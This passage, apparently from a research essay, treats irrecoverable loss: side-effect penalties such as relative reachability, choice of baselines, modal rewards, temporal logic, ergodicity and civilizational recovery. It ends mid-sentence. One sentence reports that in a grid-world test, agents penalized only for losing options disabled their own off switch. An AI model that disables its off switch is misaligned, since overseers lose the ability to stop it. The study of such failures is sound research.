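All these methods need someone to say what failure is. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind wanted an agent to avoid unnecessary damage without a list of everything it might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the examples of a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room and one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only the first is unnecessary. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they use a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. At each step the agent receives

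r − β·d(s; s′),

where r is the ordinary reward, β sets the size of the penalty, and d measures how far the current state s departs from a baseline state s′.

Their measures of d start from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N].

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor used only to calculate R. If γ_r = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y under any policy. If γ_r is below 1, R also falls as y takes more steps to reach, so delay counts as a partial loss.

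The simplest measure is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 once the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking one vase receives the same penalty as breaking a hundred. *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses a related penalty based on how reversible each action appears to be, which is also the same for all completely irreversible actions.

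Relative reachability instead compares the reachability of every state x in the set S of all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Each term is the reachability that x has lost compared with the baseline, and gains count as zero. The result is the average loss over all states.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. After pushing it back, though, the agent would be on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting position on either path. Unreachability is therefore 1 in both cases, and the agent has no reason to take the longer path. Relative reachability is higher for the corner, because the agent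 can no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere.

The experiments confirmed this. On a scale where 0 is the unsafe path and 1 is the safe one, agents with no penalty and agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0, whichever baseline they used. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. The scores are averages over 20 training runs, using the best of eight values of β for each penalty, so a badly chosen β is unlikely to explain why the unreachability penalty failed.

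### The choice of baseline

Relative reachability also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent every irreversible change, including changes that people want. In another grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with a relative reachability penalty and this baseline took the dish off the belt.

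A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. This solves the sushi problem but may lead the agent to undo its own work. In a test that rewarded agents for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, some took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed. The vase would have broken without them, so keeping it intact counted as a deviation from the baseline.

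Krakovna and colleagues prefer a third baseline, in which the agent acts as it did until the previous step and then does nothing. Since this comparison could miss delayed damage, they also project the actual and baseline states forward, assuming the agent does nothing further. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided all three problems in their tests. But they point out that doing nothing can be disastrous. A driver who stops steering on a winding road will crash, and compared with a crash, an agent that spills coffee in the car has done no damage.

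The formulas also measure what the agent can reach, which may differ from what others can reach. For example, a dictator who takes control of a country may gain options while everyone else loses them. In one test with the second baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled their own off switch. Penalizing gains as well as losses prevented this, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it can also discourage beneficial changes.

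### States counted, not valued

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. Suppose a world has ten states, all of which the agent can reach with certainty, and γ_r = 1. One is a trap the agent cannot leave, which gives a reward of 0 per step. Eight are ordinary states that give a reward of 1, and one gives a reward of 100. An agent that enters the trap loses access to the other nine states, so the penalty is 0.9. If the agent instead loses access only to the best state, the penalty is 0.1.

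The first agent has lost all its possible long-run reward and the second has lost 99%, yet the first penalty is nine times the second. The measure can also overstate a loss. An agent that loses all eight ordinary states but keeps the best one has a penalty of 0.8, although it can still earn 100 per step forever. The penalty also depends on how finely the modeler divides the world into states. If the modeler used 91 states to represent the best situation, the penalty for losing it would be 0.91.

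Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest adding weights learned from human feedback. With weights proportional to reward, the scores in the example become 1 for the trap and 0.93 for losing the best state. The weights are a clear improvement, but they don't account for substitutes. If two states had a reward of 100 instead of one, losing either would score about 0.48, even though the agent could use the other. Weights also require someone to judge how good each state is, which the measure was meant to avoid.

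A related measure, attainable utility, replaces individual states with a set of reward functions and tracks how much the agent's ability to pursue each one has changed. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this measure and explains the idea behind it, that an action with large effects on many different goals probably affects the true goal too. The measure would miss a loss that affects only a goal outside the set.

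Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, measure irreversibility from behavior instead. They train a network to give higher numbers to states that tend to come later in a run, so a large increase marks a change that is rarely reversed. Breaking a hundred vases scores about a hundred times as much as breaking one. But the result depends on whose behavior the network is trained on. A network trained on the behavior of someone who repairs pottery might learn that vases tend to go from broken to whole. Rahaman and colleagues therefore use an agent that acts at random. Their measure shows which changes tend not to reverse under random behavior, whereas relative reachability concerns what the best policy could reverse.

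### The six cases

Applying the tube and the dead-end test to the six cases requires a definition of failure. In the table, the agent counts as failing if it is still earning 0 at the end of 10,000 steps. For relative reachability, the table uses a world of ten states, all reachable before the event, with γ_r = 1.

| Case | In the tube? | Lowest achievable probability of failure | Relative reachability penalty |
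|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Temporary setback | No | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Single large loss | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Closed trap | Yes | 1 (dead end) | 0.9 |
| 4. Trap with a narrow exit | Yes | 0.99 | 0.891 |
| 5. Trap with an unused exit | No | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Permanent plateau | No | 0 | 0.1 |

In case 4, the opponent in the worst-case game decides whether the exit exists, and always decides that it doesn't. The agent is therefore in the tube as soon as it enters the trap, even if the exit would exist 99 times in 100. The dead-end test is just as extreme in the other direction, because any chance of escape, whether 1% or one in a billion, keeps the state from being a dead end. Engineers who want a guarantee have good reason to ignore an exit that may not exist, and a doctor has good reason to keep treating a patient who has a slight chance of recovery.

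The probability is more informative than either verdict. The rule of Fatemi and colleagues lets a policy enter the trap in case 4 at most 1% of the time, and their practical threshold of −0.25 would trigger a warning. As with Greaves's definition, the verdict depends on the agent's evidence, because the agent is in a dead end once it learns there is no exit.

Case 5 counts as safe under both tests because, like V*, they assume that the agent will use the best control available. Greaves's objection to V* therefore applies to them too. Reachability can also be defined without this assumption. Rao and colleagues define the safe set of a particular policy, which contains only the states from which that policy avoids failure. In case 5, the agent is inside the largest possible safe set but outside the safe set of the policy it follows, so recovery is possible but will not happen under that policy.

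In case 6 the agent never earns 0, so neither test detects a loss. A designer could define closing the better route as a failure but, as with a constraint, only after learning that the route exists. Relative reachability detects the loss without such a definition, but the penalty is only 0.1, and it applies only if the agent has discovered the better state. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents estimated reachability from the moves they had already seen and treated any other state as unreachable until they found a way to it. An agent that closed off a route it had never explored would therefore receive no penalty for the loss.

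## Which models can state that recovery is impossible

An agent in case 4, the trap with a narrow exit, is already lost by control engineers' worst-case standard, but it is not in a dead end. The two tests give different results because "the agent can recover" has several meanings. Some models can't express any of these meanings, because whether an agent can recover depends on runs that never happen as well as the one that does.

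### Four claims about recovery

Here, "return" means reaching a state where the best attainable long-run value is as high as it was before the event. Four different claims about return are possible. For case 4, where an exit exists only one time in a hundred, the table uses what the agent knows on entry, before it finds out whether an exit exists.

| Claim | Meaning | Cases where it holds after the event |
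|---|---|---|
| Possible return | Some policy has a non-zero chance of getting back | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Almost-sure return | Some policy gets back with probability 1 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Worst-case return | Some policy gets back whatever the disturbances | 1, 2, 5 |
| Actual return | The policy the agent follows gets back with probability 1 | 1, 2 |

Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, describe possible, almost-sure and worst-case return as games in which two players choose the outcomes of the agent's actions. Return is possible if the agent gets back when a friendly player chooses every outcome. Worst-case return requires the agent to get back even when a hostile player chooses every outcome. Almost-sure return, the intermediate case, requires that the friendly player can still bring the agent back after the hostile player has chosen for as long as it likes. Pistore and Vardi also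 allow more complicated sequences of turns, including endless ones, and prove that when the goal is to reach a target, every such game is equivalent to one of these three.

The games contain no probabilities, but *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) explains that the intermediate game corresponds to reaching the target with probability 1. If return always remains possible under the agent's policy in a finite process, there are numbers n and p > 0 such that the agent always has at least a chance p of returning within the next n steps. The chance of not returning in k successive periods of n steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

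A jammed door shows how almost-sure return differs from worst-case return. Suppose each attempt to open it succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that keeps trying has a 37% chance of still being inside after 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance after 1,000, so return is almost sure. But an opponent who chooses the outcomes can keep the door shut forever. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021), on planning without probabilities, traces the difference to whether the planner assumes that actions are fair or adversarial. Assuming fairness is reasonable if the door is stiff, but not if someone may be holding it shut.

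Actual return depends on what the agent does, and it neither implies worst-case return nor follows from it. An agent that keeps trying the jammed door will return, although worst-case return fails. In case 5, worst-case return holds, but the agent never returns because it doesn't use the exit. Greaves rejected the best possible conduct as a measure of humanity's potential because what people could do differs from what they will do. A single successful run shows only that return was possible, as when one agent in a hundred gets out of the trap in case 4.

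### Unconditional irrecoverability

A loss is unconditionally irrecoverable if even possible return fails, under every set of transition rules that the evaluator still considers and over any horizon:

P(return at some time | π, τ) = 0 for every policy π and every τ in M.

Here τ is a set of transition rules and M contains all the sets still under consideration.

In a finite model, a search of limited length covers every horizon. If there are 20 states, an agent that can ever reach a given state has some chance of reaching it within 19 steps, because the shortest route never visits a state twice.

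The transition rules are harder to handle. In case 4, an agent that has just entered a trap doesn't know whether it is one of the few with an exit. The agent still considers rules under which an exit exists, so its loss is not yet unconditionally irrecoverable. If it then learns that the trap has no exit, the loss becomes unconditionally irrecoverable, even though the trap hasn't changed.

The definition applies to the situation after an event, not to the action that caused it. Canonaco and colleagues would classify an action as irreversible even if only one of its 100 possible outcomes were hopeless. This is a sensible warning before the action, but afterwards the agent may be in one of the 99 harmless outcomes.

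Even extinction fails to meet the standard of unconditional irrecoverability if M includes physics in which a quantum fluctuation could restore humanity, as in Greaves's objection. Anyone who uses the standard therefore has to leave out some remote possibilities and should say which ones. The standard is also too strict to define existential catastrophe, since it would exclude a takeover that people had a 1% chance of escaping.

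### Rewards that depend on what is possible

An ordinary reward R(s, a) depends only on the agent's current state and action. Skalse and Abate define a modal reward, R◇(s, a, τ), which also depends on the transition rules τ. They take the term from philosophy, where "nothing travels faster than light" is a categorical claim and "nothing can travel faster than light" is a modal one. A modal reward might subtract 1 for every step the agent spends in a state from which it cannot return to its starting point.

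Suppose an agent starts in a hall, where it can stay or enter a room. Inside the room, it can wait or try the door. In one environment the door works, and in another it has locked behind the agent. The table gives the scores of two policies under this modal reward, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Door works | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall forever | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the room and wait forever | 0 | −9 |

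Neither policy ever tries the door, so each passes through the same states and takes the same actions in both environments. Any ordinary reward therefore gives each policy the same score in both environments, so it cannot rank the policies equally in one and unequally in the other.

An ordinary reward is enough for either environment alone. If the door works, a reward of 0 everywhere produces the tie. If it is locked, a reward of −1 for each step in the room produces the right ranking. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3 generalizes the example. For any one set of transition rules, some ordinary reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does, because a designer can insert those rules into the modal reward and treat the result as an ordinary reward. But no single ordinary reward does this for every set of rules, unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

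A modal reward is vacuous if some ordinary reward gives the same ranking in every environment. The negative half of the theorem follows from this definition, so the harder part is showing that a given task's modal reward is not vacuous. The hall and the room show this for the task of keeping a way back open.

### The same limit in temporal logic

Computer scientists found a similar limit in the languages they use to specify how programs should behave. Linear temporal logic describes single runs, with operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). A system satisfies a formula if all of its runs do. Computation tree logic adds A ("on every run from here") and E ("on some run from here"). In that language, "it is always possible to return to the start" becomes

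AG EF start,

which means that at every point on every run, some continuation leads to the start.

Linear temporal logic cannot express the statement "it is always possible to reach normal operation". Gordon gives a short proof in lecture slides for a Cambridge course, crediting Huth and Ryan's textbook *Logic in Computer Science*. The proof can be adapted to traps by comparing two systems. The first starts in a trap and can either stay there or leave for normal operation, where it then remains. The second starts in the same trap but has no way out. Its only run, staying in the trap forever, is also a possible run of the first system. Any linear-time formula that holds on every run of the first system must therefore hold for the second. But the statement about reaching normal operation is true of the first system and false of the second.

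These systems correspond to cases 5 and 3. *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) uses almost the same pair to prove that linear temporal logic cannot express even the simpler claim that a condition P is reachable from the current state.

Linear temporal logic can still state that a particular trap is closed. The formula "normal operation never returns" describes a single run, and if it holds on every run the environment allows, recovery is impossible. But the logic can't express the general requirement that an agent never enter such a trap. An evaluator who checks only the runs of the agent's own policy would also get case 5 wrong, because normal operation never returns on those runs either.

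Even a complete list of the possible runs may not show when an option disappears. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, reproduces a textbook example with two vending machines, each of which takes a coin and then delivers soda or beer. One machine keeps both drinks available until it selects one. The other has a button for each drink and blocks one of the buttons after the customer pays. The possible sequences of payments and drinks are identical, so no linear-time formula about them can distinguish the machines, even though the second machine makes one drink unavailable before delivery.

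*Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport 1998) contains a result very similar to Theorem 3. No linear-time formula means "always possibly P" in general, but for any particular system, one can write a formula that is valid exactly when P always remains possible in that system. The formula must include the system's specification, just as the matching ordinary reward must include the transition rules.

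Lamport also doubts that possibility properties are usually worth proving. In a comment on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he points out that someone without a bank account could withdraw money from a cash machine if a meteorite hit it. Customers want to know that they will get their money if they press the right buttons. This is a fair criticism of possible return as an assurance of safety, because an agent in a trap needs more than a conceivable accident that would free it. But it also explains why it is so informative to learn that return is impossible, since no plan could free an agent that no accident could free.

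### Priorities and risk aversion

A single ordinary reward function also generally cannot express two other natural ways of guarding against disaster. Suppose a designer has one reward function for safety and another for output. Skalse and Abate prove that a single ordinary reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the two. It therefore cannot represent lexicographic priorities, where output only breaks ties in safety, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that always agree. It also cannot represent maximizing output subject to a minimum level of safety, unless the minimum makes no difference or the two rewards rank policies identically.

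A weighted sum of safety and output doesn't guarantee that safety comes first, because some policies differ very little in safety. With a weight of 1 million on safety, a difference in risk of one in 10 million counts for only 0.1, so one extra unit of output outweighs it. If a finite process has only finitely many policies, a large enough weight does give safety priority. But the designer would need to know the smallest difference in risk between policies, and policies that randomize can make that difference as small as they like. This limitation matters because a lexicographic ranking, which compares output only when safety is equal, can still rank risky policies by their risk, while an absolute ban treats them all as equally bad.

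The obstacle for risk aversion is different. Economists often represent risk aversion with a concave function of the total return, such as the square root, so that each further unit adds less. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent chooses between a certain return of 5 and a gamble with equal chances of 11 and 0. The gamble has the higher average return, 5.5, but its average square root is only 1.66, compared with 2.24 for the certain return.

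Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, two ordinary rewards that rank all conceivable runs identically must have returns that differ only in scale and by an added constant. Apart from trivial cases, no ordinary reward can therefore have a return equal to the square root of another reward's return. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend on how much the agent has already collected, which its current state need not record. The state does record this in some special environments, such as those with only one way to reach each state.

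A designer can often get around this limitation by adding the total reward collected so far to the state, but that would not help with irrecoverability. Concave functions of return and lexicographic rankings of returns depend only on what happens in the agent's runs, so they give the same score to a closed trap and a trap with an exit the agent never uses.

### What a planner can do with an ordinary reward

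An agent may not need a modal reward to avoid traps, because V* already depends on the transition rules, so a good planner takes them into account. Suppose the hall in the earlier example gives a reward of 1 per step and the room gives 0. With γ = 0.9, V* is 10 in the hall. In the room it is 9 if the door works, because the agent can return to the hall in one step, and 0 if the door is locked. The planner can therefore distinguish the two environments even though both use the same ordinary reward.

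Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer can make any policy optimal if it always takes the same action in the same state. The designer gives a reward of 0 for the actions the policy takes and −1 for all others. An ordinary reward is therefore enough if the task is only to get one such policy in a known environment.

The objection is correct when the planner knows the environment and the reward reflects the loss. An agent that does not know about the door may face the Heaven or Hell problem again. If the room gave a reward of 2 per step instead of 0, the planner would enter it and stay there whether or not the door worked. V* would not protect a designer who wanted to keep the hall accessible for a reason missing from the reward.

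Even when both conditions hold, an ordinary reward may rank imperfect policies differently than a modal task would. Suppose the hall still gives a reward of 1 per step and now leads to two rooms. Room A has a working door and gives no reward, while Room B has no way out and gives 0.1 per step.

| Room | Value if the agent waits there forever | Best attainable value |
|---|---|---|
| A: working door, reward 0 | 0 | 9 |
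| B: no way out, reward 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

A perfect planner would stay in the hall. Between the two imperfect policies, the ordinary reward favors waiting in room B, while a task that requires the agent to keep a way back open favors waiting in room A. Skalse and Abate focus on rankings because training in complex environments often fails to find the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Room A is also preferable in practice because someone can later improve the policy and get the agent out, whereas no improvement would get it out of room B.

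V* can supply what the ordinary reward lacks. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent learns the best attainable value for one or more side tasks and uses the results in its main reward. To keep the start state within reach, they suggest multiplying the ordinary reward by

tanh(V₁*(s′)),

where s′ is the next state and V₁* is the best attainable value when the only reward is 1 for entering the start state. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1, so an agent earns nothing for moving to a state from which it can't return.

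This multiplier depends much more on whether return is possible than on how probable it is. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent can collect the side reward at every step once it returns. If return is immediate and certain, V₁* is about 100 and the multiplier is 1. If the return probability is 1%, V₁* is about 1 and the multiplier is still 0.76.

Skalse and Abate have not implemented the method, and they expect it to converge only if the agent explores infinitely often. An agent cannot do this in a single run once it has entered a closed trap, so the method needs a simulator, resets or prior knowledge, as do most other ways of learning where traps are.

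### How the five models compare

Only some of the models describe the environment in a way that lets us derive that recovery is impossible. Others can use this information if a designer supplies it, and the rest cannot represent it. The table lists the product model separately from the model with unbounded losses because the two versions of regret give different results.

| Model | Impossibility of recovery | Reason |
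|---|---|---|
| Regret with unbounded losses | Cannot represent it | The agent has the same options after any loss |
| Regret in the chance of survival (product model) | Needs it as a label | The designer decides which events are final |
| Trap states | Derives it | V* depends on the transition rules |
| Zero-violation constraints | Need it as a label | The designer decides which states or actions to forbid |
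| CVaR of the return | Cannot represent it | The score depends only on how the returns are distributed |
| Reachability | Derives it | The analysis asks where some policy can lead |

Banning actions that lower V* and applying CVaR to the drop in V* both rely on V* to identify the irrecoverable loss. Likewise, a constraint that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state differs from an ordinary ban because checking it requires a reachability calculation.

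The models that derive impossibility establish different claims. A fall in V* shows that the agent has lost value, but in case 4 V* falls to 1% of its former level while return is still possible. To test whether return is possible, a modeler can set the reward to 1 at every step after the agent returns and 0 before. The best attainable long-run value is then the highest probability of ever returning, which is zero exactly when return is impossible. Relative reachability uses similar probabilities but averages them over all states, so the result doesn't show which state the agent can no longer reach.

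Reachability tests differ in the same way. If the bad outcome is never returning, a dead end is a state from which return is impossible. For a state to be in the backward reachable tube, return only has to fail in the worst case, so recovery may still be possible.

Each of these derivations uses one set of transition rules. To show that recovery is impossible unconditionally, the modeler has to repeat the calculation for every set still under consideration, and the results will still leave out any recovery route that nobody included. In Shaik and Venkataraman's experiment, objects that fell off the table were irrecoverable until the researchers added a shelf within the robot arm's reach.

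Lamport recommends checking for this kind of mistake with proofs of possibility. If a model of a cash machine makes it impossible for anyone to press a button, the model is wrong. A modeler who derives that recovery is impossible can likewise check whether the model leaves out actions that people could take in reality.

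## How the time horizon decides whether a loss is permanent

Whether a model treats a loss as permanent depends on how long escape takes compared with the period over which the model counts reward. If a trap opens after a million steps, any test without a deadline classes the loss as recoverable, but an agent with only 1,000 steps left cannot escape in time.

### A constant chance of escape

Suppose an agent in a trap has the same chance q of escaping at every step. The probability that it gets out within T steps is

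1 − (1 − q)^T.

With q = 0.0001, the probability of recovery is 9.5% at T = 1,000, 63% at T = 10,000 and 99.995% at T = 100,000. The trap is the same in all three calculations, but the loss looks almost permanent over the shortest horizon and almost certain to be reversed over the longest.

Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose the trap costs the agent 1 per step until it escapes. The expected discounted loss L is the 1 lost now plus, with probability 1 − q, the same expected loss again one step later:

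L = 1 + γ(1 − q)L, so L = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

If we normalize L by multiplying it by 1 − γ, as Kosoy does with value, and write H for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), the result simplifies to

(1 − γ)L = 1/(1 + q(H − 1)).

The loss is about half that of a closed trap when H equals 1/q, the average number of steps until escape. The table gives the normalized loss for several traps, including case 4.

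| Trap | H = 100 | H = 10,000 | H = 1,000,000 | H = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| q = 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| q = 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| q = 0 (closed) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 4: 1% chance that an exit exists | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

As γ approaches 1, the loss tends to 0 for every positive q but stays at 1 for q = 0. Kosoy's definition of a trap uses this limit, so a state that takes the agent a million years on average to escape doesn't count as a trap. A short horizon causes the opposite error, because over 100 steps the temporary setback in case 1 looks the same as a closed trap.

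### The price of a permanent loss

With γ = 0.99, losing everything forever, at 1 per step, is as bad as a one-off loss of 100. The single loss of 1,000 in case 2 is therefore ten times as bad. The two are equally bad at γ = 0.999, and the permanent loss is worse only when γ is higher, meaning the agent is more patient.

If each step is a year, γ = 0.99 means welfare counts for 1% less with every year of delay. Everything after the first 500 years then makes up only 0.7% of the total value of an endless future. At this discount rate, a collapse that lasts 500 years counts as almost as bad as one that lasts forever.

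### Averages that no single run experiences

In case 4, a longer horizon barely changes the loss, because 99 in 100 agents never escape, whereas with a constant q every agent eventually does.

Ergodicity helps explain the difference. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if the average over infinitely many runs at one step equals the average along a single, infinitely long run. In a weaker version, asymptotic ergodicity, the two averages only have to agree in the long run. A trap with a constant q meets the weaker standard because both averages approach the normal reward of 1. Case 4 does not, because the average across runs is 0.01 per step, while one run in 100 averages 1 and the other 99 average 0. For an agent with only one run, the 0.01 is just the chance that its run averages 1.

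Baumann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk per trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route averages 80, but a robot that keeps taking the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

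This example is mainly a warning against short horizons. If the robot plans for 22 trips or fewer, the direct route has the higher expected total, but for any larger number of trips the safe route does. The direct route's expected total can never exceed 8,910 points, while the safe route's grows without limit. Ordinary expected value therefore gives the right answer if the horizon is long enough.

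The second example is a stronger challenge to expected value. An agent starts with 100 and repeatedly bets everything on a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average over all runs grows by 5% per toss and reaches about 13,000 after 100 tosses. But a head and a tail together multiply the agent's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the median agent has about 0.5 left after 100 tosses. Around 14% of agents are ahead by then, and a few very large fortunes account for most of the average. An agent that bets a quarter of its wealth each time has a lower average, but its wealth typically grows by about 0.6% per toss.

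Baumann and colleagues conclude that expected value is a poor objective when an individual agent's performance matters. They add that maximizing the long-run average reward does not solve the problem, because the standard method still takes an expectation over runs. They say it is an open question how discounting fits in.

The argument is convincing for an agent that repeatedly bets its own wealth. It is weaker for a choice that happens only once, because expected value can then be used to weigh possible outcomes, as Greaves does, without predicting what will happen in any one run. The main alternative that Baumann and colleagues discuss is the long-run growth rate of wealth. This rate is minus infinity for any policy that repeatedly runs a fixed risk of losing everything, however small the risk, so it makes all such policies equally bad. The minus-infinity barrier has the same drawback.

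### The horizon of a civilization

Humanity's time horizon is long but finite. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit as saying that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. A collapse lasting 1,000 years would take up a millionth of that time, and one lasting a million years would take up a thousandth. On this horizon, both are temporary setbacks if people survive them.

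But survivors may die out before they recover. If the yearly chance of recovery is q and the yearly chance of extinction is e, and both are small and constant, the probability that recovery comes first is about

q/(q + e).

A constant chance of escape then no longer guarantees eventual escape, as in case 4. The genus *Homo* has survived natural dangers for long enough to suggest that e is about one in 870,000. If q is one in a million, the chance of ever recovering is 47%.

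Optimists assume a much larger q. Some put the chance that civilization would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%, even after a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people and left 8 million survivors. Luisa Rodriguez, in a draft written in 2019 and 2020, estimated the chance at 97% to 99.99% for a collapse that returned people to hunting and gathering. Agriculture arose independently in several places once the climate had stabilized, so it would probably arise again. Rodriguez expected surviving books, tools and knowledge to make industrialization 3 to 90 times as fast as the first time. Her best guess was that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range was 1,000 to 33,000 years.

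The range of 97% to 99.99% is the chance that natural extinction does not come first, assuming that survivors who last long enough will rebuild. Rodriguez's model of the industrial revolution has the same assumption built in, because it uses an exponential distribution, which gives industrialization the same chance of starting each year. In a pessimistic version, industrialization takes 90,000 years on average after the start of agriculture. Even if surviving knowledge did not speed this up, the formula above would give a 91% chance that industrialization came before extinction. However, the industrial revolution happened only once, and Rodriguez acknowledges that a single case is weak evidence of how often the right conditions arise.

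Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong. She now considers lasting stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years, which would keep q very low for most of that time.

The yearly chance of recovery could also decline as machines rust and people with useful skills die. Suppose it is 1% in the first year. If it stayed at 1%, survivors would be certain to recover eventually, after 100 years on average. If it instead fell by 1% of its value each year, they would have a 37% chance of never recovering, even with no risk of extinction. Recovery is therefore not guaranteed even if its yearly chance never reaches zero.

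*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures for civilization over 1,000 years. No collapse is permanent, because the model assumes that a civilization lies dormant for a set period after each one and then regains part of its original resources.

In the scenario "Living with the Land", a society has scarce resources, which last for 240 years with the baseline values. After that, each collapse brings 100 years of dormancy, followed by enough resources for 24 years of activity. The society is active for 38% of the 1,000 years, but extending the same rules to 10,000 years lowers the figure to 21%.

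The simulated society keeps only a fifth of its technology at each collapse and rebuilds little in 24 years, so its later technology peaks settle at about 18% of the starting level. It recovers after every collapse in the sense that it becomes active again, but it permanently loses most of its technology. Blanco and colleagues note that values such as the length of dormancy are assumptions, not empirical estimates, so the simulation is not evidence that civilizations recover.

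### Doubts about population recovery

Alexandrie and Eden challenge optimism about recovery more fundamentally. They divide the share of future lives lost in a catastrophe by the share of current lives lost. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years at a constant size, but a disaster halves the population for 1,000 years before it recovers fully. Then 50% of current lives are lost but only 0.05% of future lives, so the ratio is 0.001. If the population instead stays at half its former level forever, the ratio is 1, as for extinction.

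They find that only one of three population models clearly predicts recovery after a disaster that kills people but leaves land and capital intact. That is the Malthusian model, in which natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old level. If social norms determine family size instead, survivors have no reason to make up the loss.

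The third model, Barro–Becker, treats having children as an economic choice. Survivors earn higher wages, so they can afford more children, but time spent raising them also costs more in lost earnings. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%. Larger losses grow over time, and those of around 35% grow the most relative to their initial size.

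A war that killed half the population and destroyed half of all capital would leave the ratio of capital to workers unchanged, so wages would stay the same and people would have as many children as before. The economic models would therefore typically predict a population permanently half as large as it would have been. The Malthusian model would still predict recovery if the war spared natural resources. Alexandrie explains in a summary of the version published in 2025 that none of the three models would predict recovery if land and other resources shrank in the same proportion.

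Much depends on whether such effects last. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that a combination of malaria nets and capital investment could save a life for $45,000 without changing the ratio of capital to workers. If the resulting population increase lasts as long as humanity does, and there will be 10²⁴ future lives, spending $100 adds about 275 billion lives. They warn against taking the figure literally and acknowledge that it assumes the Barro–Becker model will hold indefinitely.

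That assumption is hard to defend over a million years. Suppose there is a 1% chance per century that changes in norms or technology bring the population back to its former path. The shortfall then lasts 10,000 years on average, and the ratio falls from 1 to about 0.01. Such changes could also reduce the population further, so this example doesn't prove that it would recover. But a steady state in an economic model is weak evidence that a loss is permanent.

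Whether a population recovers also depends on the kind of collapse. Alexandrie and Eden note that economists generally consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern fertility, because industry has freed populations from the limits of natural resources. A collapse that destroyed industry might restore those limits, and the population could then grow back. The doubts about population recovery therefore seem strongest for disasters that leave a modern economy running. After a deeper collapse, it is harder to say whether technology would recover than whether the population would.

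Optimistic estimates of recovery mostly concern technology, whereas Alexandrie and Eden study population. The essay *Irrecoverable collapse* connects the two by pointing out that technological progress may depend on the number of people. It adds that a second industrial revolution would have to do without the easily accessible fossil fuels that people have already used. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, argue that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would cause a rapid decline in population even without a catastrophe, and that a smaller population would be vulnerable to threats that a larger one could survive. A low population could therefore both reduce q and increase e, making permanent loss more likely.

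### Returning to the same dangers

Even if civilization is certain to recover from a collapse, it may not regain everything it lost. Suppose humanity must get through one dangerous period, such as the development of AI more capable than people, before its future is secure. If civilization gets through that period but later collapses and rebuilds, it has to develop the same technologies and face the same dangers again.

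Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at about one in six. If this is the risk of the dangerous period, a collapse after humanity has survived it lowers the chance of a good future from 100% to 83%, even if recovery is certain, because humanity must go through the period again. This 17% loss falls below Greaves's thresholds of 50% or 90% for an existential catastrophe, but it is far larger than the loss from the delay, since 1,000 years is only 0.0001% of a billion.

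A collapse before the dangerous period would add much less risk, because humanity would have had to face the danger anyway. It would add risk mainly if the survivors were less able to cope with the danger.

Setbacks may also happen more than once. Let p be the risk of existential catastrophe each time humanity goes through the dangerous period, and s the chance that a successful passage is followed by a collapse that forces humanity to start again. The total risk E satisfies

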